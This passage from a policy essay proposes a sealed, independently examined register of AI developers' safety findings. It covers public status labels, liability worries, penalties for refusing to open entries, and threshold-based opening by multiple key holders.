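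The register could also make hype more credible. Sealing a false claim takes almost no effort, and "registered with an independent body" would look impressive in a press release. Each entry should therefore have a public status, such as "not examined", "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and developers should have to include that status when they cite the entry. Examiners should also test whether the finding is as special as the developer suggests. Schneier points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, comparable to Mythos Preview in capability.

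Sealed ratings can provide evidence against hype once someone opens them. Garrity found that, among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. The gap is large even if maintainers are somewhat lenient.

Company lawyers will worry about liability, because a dated record of what staff knew is useful to anyone who later sues. The easiest way to avoid creating one is to write less down. OpenAI might have been in a worse legal position over the Medicare break-in if it had sealed its first report on 12 August. The protection that Australia plans for companies that report on time would reduce this fear if it also covered prompt registration. It should not excuse the harm itself, or companies could gain immunity just by registering.

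The most difficult objection is that the scheme burdens honest developers most. They pay for examiners, expose their mistakes and acquire a long list of alarming entries, while a dishonest rival registers nothing and looks safe. Anthropic has experienced a mild form of this. Garrity could criticise its ledger's infrequent updates and inconsistent totals only because Anthropic had published it. LawAI, a legal research institute, says incident reporting is mandatory partly because companies are reluctant to disclose serious events. For the same reason, a voluntary register would probably attract the companies that least need one.

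### Making silence expensive

Governments could require every large developer to keep a sealed log and register the findings behind major safety decisions. If each developer's fee depended on its revenue, with no charge per entry, an honest lab would not pay more for registering more findings.

Refusing to open a commitment also has to hurt a developer more than the embarrassment it avoids. Under the nocherry specification, the only penalty for a missing item is weaker trust in the person who committed to it. That may be enough for a benchmark author but probably not for a company about to sell shares. A developer could instead deposit money with the registrar and lose it if an entry became overdue without an accepted reason. A $1 million deposit would not deter a company that stood to gain $50 million by hiding a bad result.

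Other penalties can increase with the stakes. The registrar could mark the entry overdue on a public page and notify the regulator the same day. A government could refuse to consider the finding as evidence in a consultation, and a journal could refuse to publish it, as *Science* did with Microsoft's first submission. Courts could be allowed to assume that an unopened record would have hurt the developer's case.

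The threshold rule also gives the developer less reason to refuse. If three of the five holders can open the record without the developer, the contents will still reach the public or examiners, and the register will show that the developer tried to prevent it.
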